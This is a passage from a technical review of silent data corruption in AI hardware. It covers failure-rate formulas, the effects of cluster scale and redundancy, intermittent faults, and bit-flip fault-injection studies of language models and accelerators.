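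The full range applies only if all three factors are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the likely range shrinks to about fiftyfold (10 to the power √3, if each factor's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). But one bad assumption can bias several factors together. For example, many studies assume that a fault flips exactly one bit, which affects both v and c. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated a GPU down to its logic gates, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns.

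### Where the factors come from

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) give the best-known version of this calculation for neural network hardware in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. For each component of a chip, they multiply the raw rate per megabit by the component's size and its probability of silent data corruption, then add up the components. Their corruption probability already assumes that the fault is active. In most of their results, it also counts only errors that change the top-ranked class, so it covers both v and c. Multiplying this probability by a separate c would count the same reduction twice.

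One example from Li and colleagues is Eyeriss, an accelerator with a published design, which they scaled to a newer manufacturing process. Its main buffer would hold 784 kilobytes, or about 6.1 megabits. At their raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, the buffer has about 125 FIT. They report that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires the whole chip to stay below 10 FIT. If 8% of the flips in this buffer changed a decision, the buffer alone would reach that limit. A rate of 10 FIT is one failure in 11,400 years of operation for a single chip, but a million cars with one such chip each would have a failure every 100 hours if all of them were driving.

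Li and colleagues extrapolated the raw rate from a measurement on an older manufacturing process to the newer one, then multiplied it by 0.65 to correct a mistake they had found in the original paper. Their result corresponds to 164 FIT per megabyte. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022), a study of accelerators under transient faults, uses 600. Such gaps are common in reliability work. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), a guide to industrial safety systems, reports that failure rates of similar components often vary by up to a factor of three above or below the norm because of stresses where they are installed. Those stresses alone can therefore make the highest rate up to nine times the lowest.

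Some of the spread in published failure rates reflects real differences between systems. Using the same raw fault rate throughout, Li and colleagues calculated failure rates from 0.002 to 2.45 FIT for an accelerator's arithmetic circuits, depending on the network and its number format. An accelerator's failure rate therefore means little unless the network it runs is also specified.

The vulnerability factor is an average over all the places where a fault can occur, and each place should count in proportion to how likely it is to be hit. Common tools repeatedly pick a weight or activation at random and flip one of its bits, which treats every number in the network as equally likely to be hit. But a particle is more likely to hit a number that stays in the chip longer. *Thales* calculated that in YOLOv3, a network that detects objects in images, a weight in the first convolution layer was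 about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth. If errors in long-lived numbers are also more harmful than average, counting all numbers equally underestimates the vulnerability factor.

*Thales* also shows how much the activity factor can affect an estimate. On its simulated accelerator, storage elements held useful values only 37% of the time while ResNet-18, an image classifier, was running. Detailed simulation of the hardware put the classifier's accuracy after a fault at 88.4%. The quick estimate was 82.8% when it assumed that every element was always in use, and 87.0% when it used the actual figure of 37%.

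### More parts

Several of the sources, including Constantinescu in the forecast mentioned earlier, expect complexity to make faults more likely. Meta makes the strongest claim, that "fault complexity will exponentially increase" as clusters and chips grow. "Complexity" can mean more parts, thinner electrical margins, more interactions between parts, or work in which all the devices depend on one another. Each raises the likelihood of problems in a different way and by a different amount.

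The effect of more parts follows from elementary probability. If a share p of devices is defective, a device picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p. If defects are independent, n devices are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one defective device = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When n × p is much smaller than 1, the chance that at least one device is defective is close to n × p, so doubling the cluster size roughly doubles the risk. As the cluster grows further, that chance levels off near 1, while the expected number of defective devices, n × p, keeps growing.

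Meta contrasts one fault per million devices, historically, for bit flips of the kind particles cause with about one per thousand for silent data corruption in today's accelerators. For a cluster of 16,384 devices, the two shares give very different pictures:

| Share of devices affected | Expected number affected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One per million | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| One per thousand | 16 | more than 99.9999% |

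Both figures are shares of devices, not rates over time. A share makes sense for a manufacturing defect, which a chip either has or doesn't. For particle strikes, a share means little without a time period, and Meta gives none. One affected device per million would be 0.11 FIT if the period were a year and 42 FIT if it were a day.

The formula also works for rates if p is the chance of a failure within a fixed period. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites a daily failure rate of 1.5% per node (one server) at Alibaba and converts it to 84.8% a day for a system with 1,000 GPUs. This is consistent with n = 125, for 125 servers with eight GPUs each. With n = 1,000, the answer would be practically 100%. The unit of n has to match the unit of p, which is easy to get wrong when people use "node", "device" and "GPU" loosely.

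If parts fail at a constant rate, the average wait for the first failure is the mean time to failure of one part divided by the number of parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, quotes an estimate that network links with a mean life of five years would cause the first job failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs within half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing by 100,000 gives about 26 minutes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that the same rule matched the observed times well for jobs on more than 32 GPUs in Meta's research clusters. This is good evidence for the effect of scale on failures that stop a job, but only indirect evidence for its effect on silent errors, because the logs contain none.

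### Thinner margins

Adding parts raises n, the number of parts that can fail, without changing p, the probability that each one fails. A thinner electrical margin raises p. Both often happen together because designers fit more transistors on a chip by making them smaller and placing them closer together, but the thinner margin can increase the failure rate far more than the added parts do.

Suppose that the delays of a chip's critical signal paths vary around their average in a bell curve. If the clock allows for delays up to four standard deviations above the average, about 32 paths in a million are too slow. If it allows for only three, the number rises to 1,350, or 43 times as many. Doubling the number of paths would only double the number of slow ones. The bell curve is a simplification, and manufacturers test for slow paths before they ship a chip, but any distribution with a thin tail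 behaves roughly this way.

Tyagi and colleagues, in their study of language model training, expect faults from marginal circuits to become more common as transistors shrink and accelerators grow more complex. They add that training pushes hardware to its limits, which can activate defects that factory stress tests missed. The effect of a given margin is hard to predict. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) describes how voltage stress shifts the voltage at which transistors switch on, causing timing errors that lower a network's accuracy. It notes a lack of accurate models for these links.

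An operator can undo much of this effect by slowing the clock or raising the voltage. A simple chip run too fast may therefore be less reliable than a complex one with a generous margin, so "complexity" seems a poor name for this cause.

### More interactions

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950. If any pair could interact badly, ten times as many parts would create 110 times as many possible bad interactions. This is an upper limit for pairs, because engineers divide systems into modules so that most parts can't affect each other. The three overlapping bugs at Anthropic were the kind of problem that such divisions don't prevent.

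The number of tests needed to cover every possible input to a circuit grows exponentially with the number of input bits. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible pairs of inputs, which a tester that tries a billion pairs a second can cover in under five seconds. For two 32-bit numbers, the same tester would need 585 years. Meta similarly describes the space of possible data values as exponential and impractical to test.

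This makes the claim of exponentially growing "fault complexity" plausible if it refers to how hard faults are to find, but the claim has little support if it refers to how often they occur. The post contains no measurements over time showing such growth, and the formula for more parts gives growth at most proportional to n. However, a larger share of defects can escape the factory tests, because the tests cover a smaller share of the possible inputs. This raises p, but the size of the increase cannot be determined from the number of untested inputs, since most of them may be harmless.

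### Shared work

The damage from marginal devices depends on how the work is divided. Suppose one device in a thousand is marginal. If each device answers its own requests, about one request in a thousand goes to a marginal device, however many devices there are. In synchronous training, all devices work on the same step and exchange their results before the next step starts. With 16,384 devices, every step includes about 16 marginal devices.

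Visible failures halt training, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, explains that a single GPU failure or communication error can interrupt the whole job. A silent error can spread further because the other devices accept the wrong values. Training software averages the gradients, and Tyagi and colleagues note that this weakens one device's wrong weight gradient in proportion to the number of devices. Averaging doesn't help much against the largest errors, since a value of 1.7 × 10^38 is still about 10^34 after division by 16,384.

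Designers choose how many devices depend on one another. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) considers a cluster of 32,000 GPUs divided into groups that share every calculation, so one failed GPU stops its whole group. With 0.1% of GPUs down, groups of 64 leave only 94% of the cluster usable, which is again (1 − p)^n, with n = 64. Groups of eight would leave 99% usable, losing about one-eighth as much capacity.

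### Complexity that lowers failure rates

Designers also add parts to make systems more reliable. The error-correcting code described earlier adds 16 check bits to every 256 bits of data, so there are 6% more cells for a particle to hit. Suppose that each cell has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping before the hardware next checks the block. Without the code, the chance of a wrong bit is 256 in a billion. With it, two of the 272 bits have to flip, and the chance of that is

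(272 × 271 ÷ 2) × (10^−9)^2 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−14

which is about seven million times smaller, and the hardware detects nearly all of those cases anyway. (This leaves out particles that flip several neighbouring cells at once.)

Extra parts can also mask faults. If a designer doubles the size of a chip but half of it sits idle, the raw fault rate doubles but the chance that any given fault affects the result halves, so the rate of wrong results stays the same. Fault-injection experiments can test whether larger networks tolerate more faults for a similar reason.

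The classic case of protective complexity is majority voting. Three copies of a system do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, exactly two are wrong with probability 3p^2(1 − p) and all three with probability p^3. Together,

chance that the majority is wrong = 3p^2(1 − p) + p^3 = 3p^2 − 2p^3

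For p = 0.001, this probability is about 0.000003, so voting cuts the risk by a factor of 333. The formula slightly overstates the risk because two wrong copies may give different answers, in which case the voter finds no majority and can raise an alarm. But it leaves out faults in the voter. When p is above 0.5, voting increases the risk.

The independence of the copies is the weak point. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe events in which a shared cause makes several components fail, and which can defeat redundancy. A standard way to include them is the beta-factor model, where a share β of each copy's failures comes from a cause that hits all copies at once. For three copies, the risk becomes roughly

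βp + 3((1 − β)p)^2 − 2((1 − β)p)^3

With β = 5%, an invented but modest figure, the results are:

| One copy wrong | Majority wrong, no common cause | Majority wrong, 5% common cause | Risk reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.00077 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.000053 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000003 | 0.000005 | 20 |

At p = 0.001, the common cause accounts for 95% of the remaining risk. However reliable the copies are, voting can reduce the risk by a factor of at most 1/β, or 20. A fourth or fifth copy would hardly lower the remaining risk.

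For a neural network, β depends on what the copies share. A single particle strike is unlikely to affect copies run on three different servers, so β for such strikes is close to zero. Three copies run on the same marginal core with the same data may well all give the same wrong answer. Copies on different servers still share their software, so a compiler bug of the kind Anthropic found could affect them all in the same way. The risk-assessment paper *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) treats such dependence as essential to a realistic estimate of what redundancy contributes.

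Adding parts raises a system's failure rate if the system needs all of them, and lowers it if the parts can replace one another and fail independently. Large training clusters mostly need all their parts.

### Why averages mislead for intermittent faults

The product formula and the sums over parts assume that the fault rate is constant and that faults are independent. Both assumptions are reasonable for particle strikes. One strike does not change the chance of another. If the expected number of strikes in a period is μ, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k strikes as μ^k × e^−μ ÷ k!.

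The chance of a fault in any single calculation is tiny. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) converts a rate of 600 FIT per megabyte, at a billion cycles a second, into a chance of about 2 × 10^−26 per storage element per clock cycle. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) finds that even in geostationary orbit, the chance of more than one strike on an accelerator in a single iteration is negligible, and uses this to justify simulating one fault at a time.

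*Soft Error Modeling and Analysis for Microprocessors* (Xiaodong Li, 2008; not the Li of the accelerator study) examined when the standard method gives wrong results even for particle strikes. If a server alternates between 12 busy hours and 12 idle hours, half of all faults are harmless. With one fault a month, the method correctly predicts a failure every two months. But if a fault occurs once an hour and the server starts out busy, the first failure comes after about one hour, not the predicted two. Li found errors of up to 100% for very large systems, high fault rates or long uneven workloads, and negligible errors for small systems running short programs. Even a twofold error is minor compared with factors that are uncertain tenfold.

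Intermittent faults violate both assumptions much more severely. If a fleet of 10,000 machines produced 100 wrong results last month, 100 machines could have produced one error each, or a single machine could have produced all 100.

| | 100 machines, one error each | One machine, 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per machine | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected errors in a job on 1,000 random machines | 10 | 10 |
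| Chance that this job has no errors | 1 in 40,000 | 90% |
| Effect of removing the worst machine | One error fewer | No errors left |

The average is the same in both cases, but the sensible response differs. When the errors are spread out, almost every large job has a few, so it makes sense to make the software tolerate them. If they all come from one bad machine, nine jobs in ten are clean and the tenth gets all 100 errors, perhaps enough to ruin it, so finding that machine is worth a lot of effort.

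If ten laboratories each tested a different tenth of this fleet and all the errors came from one machine, nine would report no errors and the other would report ten times the true average, even though all ten had measured correctly. A researcher who found no errors in 1,000 machines and assumed a Poisson distribution would conclude that an average of 0.01 errors per machine was practically impossible, since it should have produced about ten errors.

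Errors also cluster in time. In the earlier example of a circuit that failed only under a combination of heat, a voltage dip and awkward data, nearly all errors fell in the busiest tenth of operations. Tyagi and colleagues model an intermittent fault with a random draw at each training iteration, always at the same probability. This captures how faults recur on one machine, but not bursts. At a probability of 1%, the model spreads about 100 faulty iterations over 10,000, whereas an overheated chip might produce 100 in a row. Training software that recovers from isolated errors may not recover from such a burst.

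Whole clusters show similar unevenness. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* reports that the failure rate in one of Meta's clusters moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 node-days within a year, and that a few bad machines caused one of the peaks. Figures from Google may also indicate that failures tend to occur together. In *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, Vasudev and Pichika (2026) model a system of 144 blocks of 64 chips as independent units, where one bad chip makes its whole block unhealthy. They state that at least 130 blocks are healthy 95% of the time and at least 125 are healthy 99% of the time. If the blocks were independent and equally reliable, the figure of 130 would imply at least 127 at the 99% level. The lower number would make sense if failures tend to occur together, though Google may have built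 in a safety margin.

A transient fault can also cause a cluster of errors if its effect stays in memory. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) therefore multiplies the usual product by the expected number of runs before the hardware reloads its data. This gives the correct average number of wrong results, but they occur in clusters, like the 39 in a row in the proton test by Memon and colleagues.

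Intermittent faults, such as a wire that sticks only on hot days, don't fit neatly into the categories used in safety practice. According to Verification Academy's *Similar but Different* (2023), ISO 26262 lets engineers reduce the faults in a car's chips to bit flips, which are transient, and wires stuck at 0 or 1, which are permanent. They then add up a base rate in FIT for each kind of circuit and fault.

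For intermittent faults, the raw rate is better split into the share of devices that are defective and the error rate of each defective device. That error rate is better treated as a distribution than as an average. If one device in a thousand is defective, a cluster of 16,384 devices has about 16 defective ones. Together they produce about 16 errors a year if each miscalculates once a year, but about 16 errors a second if each miscalculates once a second.

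## Simulated one-off faults in trained networks

For neural networks, the vulnerability factor and the share of critical errors in the product formula usually both come from fault injection. Researchers corrupt a value in a trained network and repeat this thousands or millions of times, with a different value each time.

### One trial, step by step

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, describe a tool for doing this to language models. A trial goes roughly like this:

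1. Run the model on a prompt without any fault and record the answer. Language models normally pick each next token partly at random, so the researchers make the model always take the most probable one. Otherwise two fault-free runs could already differ.
2. Choose a place, meaning a layer, one number in that layer and one bit of that number.
3. Choose a moment: while the model reads the prompt, while it produces the first token of its answer, or at some later token.
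4. Run the model again and flip the bit at that moment. To imitate a fault in the arithmetic circuits, the tool changes an activation just after the layer has computed it. To imitate a memory fault, it changes a weight just before the layer uses it.
5. Compare the result with the fault-free run, classify the trial, restore the bit and start again.

Each trial has a single fault, because a second fault during the same answer is very unlikely. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption.

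### What one flipped bit does

As shown earlier, one flipped bit can change a bfloat16 weight of 0.5 by less than 1% or raise it to about 1.7 × 10^38. The exponent bits follow a simple rule, which Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, use to analyse training. If the bits have numbers from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), flipping bit j changes the size of the value by a factor of

2^(2^j) if the bit was 0, or 2^(−2^j) if the bit was 1

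as long as the result is still an ordinary finite number. The exponent of 0.5 is 126, or 01111110 in binary, so the rule gives:

| Exponent bit j | Stored bit | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | × 2^128 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 6 | 1 | ÷ 2^64 | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| 5 | 1 | ÷ 2^32 | 1.2 × 10^−10 |
| 4 | 1 | ÷ 2^16 | 0.0000076 |
| 3 | 1 | ÷ 2^8 | 0.00195 |
| 2 | 1 | ÷ 2^4 | 0.03125 |
| 1 | 1 | ÷ 2^2 | 0.125 |
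| 0 | 0 | × 2 | 1 |

Six of the eight flips shrink the weight, which at worst is like deleting one weight out of billions. Only flipping the top bit produces an enormous number. That bit is 0 in every value smaller than 2, which includes nearly all weights in a trained network, so about one random flip in 16 is dangerous.

The worst bit flips do less damage in other formats. Float16 also has 16 bits, but only five of them form the exponent, so the worst flip multiplies a value by 2^16 and turns 0.5 into 32,768. In an 8-bit integer, the worst flip moves the value by half of the format's range. Experimental results match this arithmetic. Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Sun and colleagues also found that float16 was the most resilient of the three floating-point formats and bfloat16 the least. In their tests,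 4-bit and 8-bit versions of one model kept nearly 100% of their performance.

In a test by Huang and colleagues, the top exponent bit seems to account for practically all the accuracy lost to random bit flips during prompt reading. They ran Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, in float16 on yes-or-no questions. It answered 84.00% correctly without faults and 62.79% when they flipped the top exponent bit of an activation while it read the prompt. One random flip in 16 hits that bit, so it alone should lower average accuracy by 21.21 ÷ 16, or about 1.3 percentage points. The measured loss for random flips at that stage was 1.29 points. The match is probably partly luck, because the figures for single bits must be noisy. Accuracy for the other bits ranged from 80.46% to 92.89%, and the upper figure is well above the fault-free result.

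### From image classifiers to language models

Most early work used image classifiers. Altenbernd and colleagues count the 2017 study by Li and colleagues, the source of some failure rates in the previous section, among the first on silent corruption in accelerators. They credit it with showing that a network's sensitivity depends on its architecture, its number format and the position of the flipped bit. The same seems to be true of language models, but their answers can run to hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it.

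Two of the largest recent studies, by Sun and by Huang, change the network's own numbers. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) work one level lower and flip bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions read, so the faults also affect the calculation of memory addresses.

| | Sun and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Chai and colleagues |
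|---|---|---|---|
| Size of models (weights) | 1.5 to 32 billion | 3.8 to 8.5 billion in the main tests | 0.12 to 3.2 billion |
| Usual fault | One or two bits of an activation, or two bits of a weight | One bit of an activation or weight | One to eight bits, each in a randomly chosen register |
| Number of trials | Over 13 million in all | 10 per question and setting | 4,000 per model in the main test |
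| What counts as harm | Wrong answers or lower text quality | Wrong answers | Any changed token, or a crash |

Across all their tests, Sun and colleagues measured an average performance loss of 2.28%. The loss was 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on tasks with written answers. The scores of multiple-choice options can shift a little without changing which option scores highest, whereas a wrong token in a written solution affects everything after it. In one of their examples, a plus sign became a minus sign halfway through a maths problem and the final answer was wrong.

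Flipping two bits of a weight in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, caused the largest loss, 13.09% on school maths problems. This figure may reflect the choice of fault as much as the network. A random pair out of 16 bits includes the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time. With these faults, 13.28% of the answers contained repeated or meaningless tokens, and flips in the two highest bits caused most of these garbled answers. Apparently the model rarely worked properly after a flip in the top exponent bit of a weight. Falcon3-7B, a model of about the same size, lost 9.36% on the same problems and gave fewer garbled answers, so the effect also depends on the network.

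The researchers chose two-bit faults for memory because error-correcting codes repair single flips. But the usual codes detect double flips, so the hardware would normally report such a fault. The memory results therefore apply more to unprotected memory, or to rarer faults that the code does not detect, than to ordinary GPU memory.

Both studies found corrupted weights more harmful than corrupted activations when the model wrote long answers. A corrupted weight affects every token that passes through its layer, whereas a corrupted activation belongs to a single token, and the next normalisation step, which rescales the numbers, often removes most of the error. On a programming test, the three models in Huang and colleagues' study solved an average of 42.43% of the problems without faults. When a fault occurred while the model was reading the prompt, the average fell to 40.18% with a corrupted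 activation and 38.23% with a corrupted weight.

The timing of a fault can matter even more. On the yes-or-no questions, a corrupted activation lowered the three models' scores by an average of 0.9 points if it occurred while they read the prompt and 4.2 points if it occurred while they generated the first token of the answer. Later faults had no effect because the first token already was the answer. Researchers who run the same number of trials for every stage have to weight the results by each stage's duration before using them as a vulnerability factor, because particles hit longer stages more often.

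A loss of accuracy is also a net figure. Sun and colleagues compare each answer with the correct one, so a fault that turns a wrong answer into a right one counts as an improvement. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, performance even rose under arithmetic faults. If faults turn 5% of all answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, although at least 8% of the answers have changed. The vulnerability factor should count all of those changes.

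Chai and colleagues count both crashes and every changed token. With one random bit flip, 21.7% of runs went wrong. For most bit positions they tested, crashes far outnumbered silent errors. Flips in the low-order bits crashed about 17% of runs and silently changed the output in fewer than 1%. The exception was the top exponent bit of 32-bit numbers, where silent errors reached about 24% in two model families. In one case, a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37. Of the silent errors they traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses, such as when the GPU wrote a correct result to the wrong place. Tools that change only weights and activations miss the address errors and most of the crashes.

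With eight flips in one run, 85.6% of runs went wrong, and Chai and colleagues describe this as severe degradation as errors accumulate. But if each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the expected figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.217)^8 = 85.9%

so the flips don't seem to make each other worse. This supports the usual practice of testing one fault at a time, at least for small numbers of faults.

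### Are larger models more resilient?

People often expect large networks to tolerate faults better because their computation is spread across many weights. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) calls large models "generally more robust" for this reason and cites an experiment in which larger image networks did better than smaller ones.

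Recent work on language models doesn't support this. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 in five sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and found no clear relationship between size and resilience. This is probably the cleanest comparison available, since all five models come from one family, though it covers only multiple-choice tests. Chai and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six tasks. The larger model was more reliable in 7 of the 18 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce. These comparisons used very few test examples because the method is slow. In each family, however, the larger model had a lower overall rate of crashes and changed tokens.

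*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. After 5,000 bit flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights answered 4.8% of questions correctly, while one with 70 billion answered 58.4%. But both models received the same number of flips, or one per 300,000 weights in the small model and one per 14 million in the large one. The large model takes up about 47 times as much memory and would collect about 47 times as many particle strikes, so a fair comparison would give it about 233,000 flips. It was presumably also more accurate than the small model before any flips.

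If harm per flip doesn't depend on model size, larger models will have more harmful flips per hour of operation. Qwen2.5-32B has about 21 times as many weights as the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so in equally exposed memory it would have about 21 times as many flips in its weights, and about 21 times as many harmful ones.

### How many trials are enough

Nobody can test every possible fault. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Special Session*, consider it infeasible even to trigger them all in networks with trillions of weights on chips with billions of transistors. Even a much smaller model, with seven billion 16-bit weights, has 112 billion bits to test. The 13 million trials by Sun and colleagues took about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 1.3 seconds each. At that speed, one GPU would need about 4,700 years to flip each bit once for a single prompt.

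Researchers therefore test a random sample, as pollsters do. The standard formula for the number of trials is

n = N ÷ (1 + e² × (N − 1) ÷ (z² × p × (1 − p)))

where N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and p is a first guess at the share of harmful faults. Without a good guess, one takes p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For very large N, the formula reduces to

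n ≈ z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e² = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 9,604

for a margin of one percentage point. The size of the network hardly matters. A million possible faults would need 9,513 trials, and 112 billion need 9,604.

A margin of error of one percentage point is fine if 20% of faults are harmful, but nearly useless if the true share is 0.1%, because the margin is then ten times the share itself. Measuring a share of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 trials.

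A campaign without a single critical error doesn't prove that the rate is zero either. If the true rate is p, the chance of no critical error in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 10,000 trials produce no critical errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the critical error rate is about 3 in 10,000. A network with that rate would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing no critical errors in 10,000 trials.

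The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and cover everything of interest. For multiple-choice and maths tasks, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 injections per question on sets of 100 questions. This gives 100,000 trials for one type of fault in one model, but the results are much more precise for those 100 questions than for questions in general.

A uniform sample can also miss small but important parts. Some language models are "mixtures of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few of several subnetworks. According to Huang and colleagues, the router makes up less than 0.1% of the weights, so 10,000 random flips would hit it fewer than ten times on average. Sun and colleagues put two-bit faults only into routers, and 78.6% of these changed the choice of subnetworks. The output text also changed in nearly half of those cases.

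### Importance sampling

A better plan is to test the dangerous places more often and correct for this afterwards. *Thales*, the accelerator study by Tyagi and colleagues, treats a network's accuracy under faults as a weighted average,

expected accuracy = sum over all faults j of p(j) × A(j)

where p(j) is the probability that a fault is fault j and A(j) is the network's accuracy when it occurs. Importance sampling draws faults with different probabilities, q(j), and multiplies each result by p(j) ÷ q(j). Faults that the researcher has tested too often then count for less, and the average is still right.

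In a hypothetical example, a flip of the top exponent bit causes a critical error 10% of the time, and a flip of any of the other 15 bits does so 0.01% of the time. The true rate over all 16 bits is 0.63%. With uniform sampling, only about 625 of 10,000 trials hit the top bit. If the researcher instead uses half of the trials to test the top bit, each critical error from that bit counts as (1/16) ÷ (1/2) = 1/8 of an error, and each one from the other bits counts as (15/16) ÷ (1/2) = 15/8.

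| | Uniform sampling | Half of the trials on the top bit |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on the top exponent bit | 625 | 5,000 |
| Expected estimate | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Uniform sampling would need about 69,000 trials to be as precise. Tyagi and colleagues report larger savings, of several orders of magnitude. They also show that a perfect sampling scheme is impossible in practice because it would require knowing the effect of every fault in advance, so they use rules of thumb about neural networks instead.

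A bad rule of thumb can make the estimate worse. If a scheme rarely tests a part of the network where faults are dangerous, most campaigns will miss the problem and produce a rate that is too low, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

### The average flip and the worst one

Most random flips do very little and a few do severe damage, so the average damage describes neither group well. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model with weights stored as 8-bit integers, by flipping three in every 10,000 weight bits at random, or about 200,000 bits at once. In most of the 500 trials the model still predicted text about as well as before, but in 26 of them (5.2%) its predictions collapsed. The researchers examined some of the collapses and found single flips that could reproduce the failure.

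If each of the 26 collapses came from one such bit, the model would have about 180 such bits, because −ln(1 − 0.052) ÷ 0.0003 ≈ 178. A single random flip among the roughly 680 million weight bits would have about a one in four million chance of hitting one. Ten thousand single flips would almost certainly hit none of them, but would still give a good estimate of the average.

The effect of a bit flip can also depend on which token the model is generating. Huang and colleagues took one maths problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token of the answer. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these tokens but fell by up to 10% at two. They suspect that such tokens are important to the reasoning, for example because they are numbers in the calculation.

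Results from random injection can't show that a network is safe from tampering, because an attacker can choose which bits to flip. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an experiment in which flipping 13 chosen bits, out of 93 million weight bits, was enough to make an image classifier malfunction. The random average is the right quantity for particle strikes, which hit bits at random. Faults from a marginal circuit aren't deliberate either, but they can corrupt the same calculation again and again, and the damage then depends on where the circuit is.

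### What researchers assume

*Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2023) reviews the wider literature on hardware faults in neural networks, and its current version extends to March 2024. The search returned 2,165 papers, of which the reviewers judged 220 eligible and classified 76 in detail. The review leaves out work tied to particular architectures, such as vision transformers, so it mostly covers image networks.

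The reviewed studies don't always agree. One found that storing numbers in 8 bits can make a network less resilient, while another found that reducing the precision makes it much more resilient. Bolchini and her co-authors conclude that no single answer holds for all cases and that each safety-critical application needs its own analysis. The studies also measure harm in many different ways, which makes them hard to compare.

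Few of the studies are easy to check. Of the 76 papers, 14 came with published software, and the reviewers marked 21 as reproducible. A paper could get that mark if its software was available or it described the method in enough detail to repeat, even if nobody had repeated the work and got the same result. Thirty-four of the papers aren't tied to any particular hardware. Such studies are quick and need few resources, but Bolchini and her co-authors warn that they are useful only if the injected errors resemble those that real hardware faults cause.

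The review classifies 49 of the papers as considering only transient faults, 19 only permanent faults and 8 both. It has no category for intermittent faults. *ReaLM* (2025), which presents a method for protecting language models, shows how intermittent faults get overlooked. It studies random transient errors in computation, assumes error-correcting codes will handle memory errors, and excludes permanent faults as "relatively straightforward to detect". That may be true of a circuit that always gives the wrong answer, but not of one like Facebook's core 59, which was wrong only for certain numbers.

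## Simulated recurring faults, and faults during training

To simulate a one-off fault, researchers choose a location, a bit and a time. For an intermittent fault, they must also decide how long it stays active, how often it returns and what it does to the signal. There is little field data to guide these choices, and the results depend heavily on them.

### Ordinary programs

The most direct comparison of transient and intermittent faults comes from ordinary software. Wei and colleagues simulated a simple processor running seven small C programs and injected 1,071,000 faults, one per run. A transient fault flipped one bit of an internal signal for a single clock cycle. An intermittent fault held one bit at 0 or at 1 for between 2 and 800 cycles. With intermittent faults of 50 cycles, the averages over the seven programs were:

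| Fault | Crash | Silent data corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Transient (bit flip) | 45% | 4% |
| Intermittent, stuck at 0 | 34% | 4% |
| Intermittent, stuck at 1 | 69% | 6% |

These percentages leave out faults in values that the processor never read.

The stuck value matters because most bits in these signals are already 0. A flip always changes the bit, but holding it at 0 usually has no effect. Holding it at 1 usually changes it, and any such change makes the number larger. Many of the signals carry memory addresses, and an address that is too high often lies outside the program's memory, which crashes the program.

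Duration matters because a longer fault acts on more values. In the program for which Wei and colleagues published the details, faults stuck at 1 had to last three cycles to cause crashes as often as transient faults, while faults stuck at 0 had to last more than 800. The crash rate levels off as faults get longer, since a long fault mostly crashes runs that a shorter one would have crashed too. Silent corruption at first becomes more common with duration, but for faults stuck at 1 it later becomes rarer, because runs that would have finished with a wrong result crash instead.

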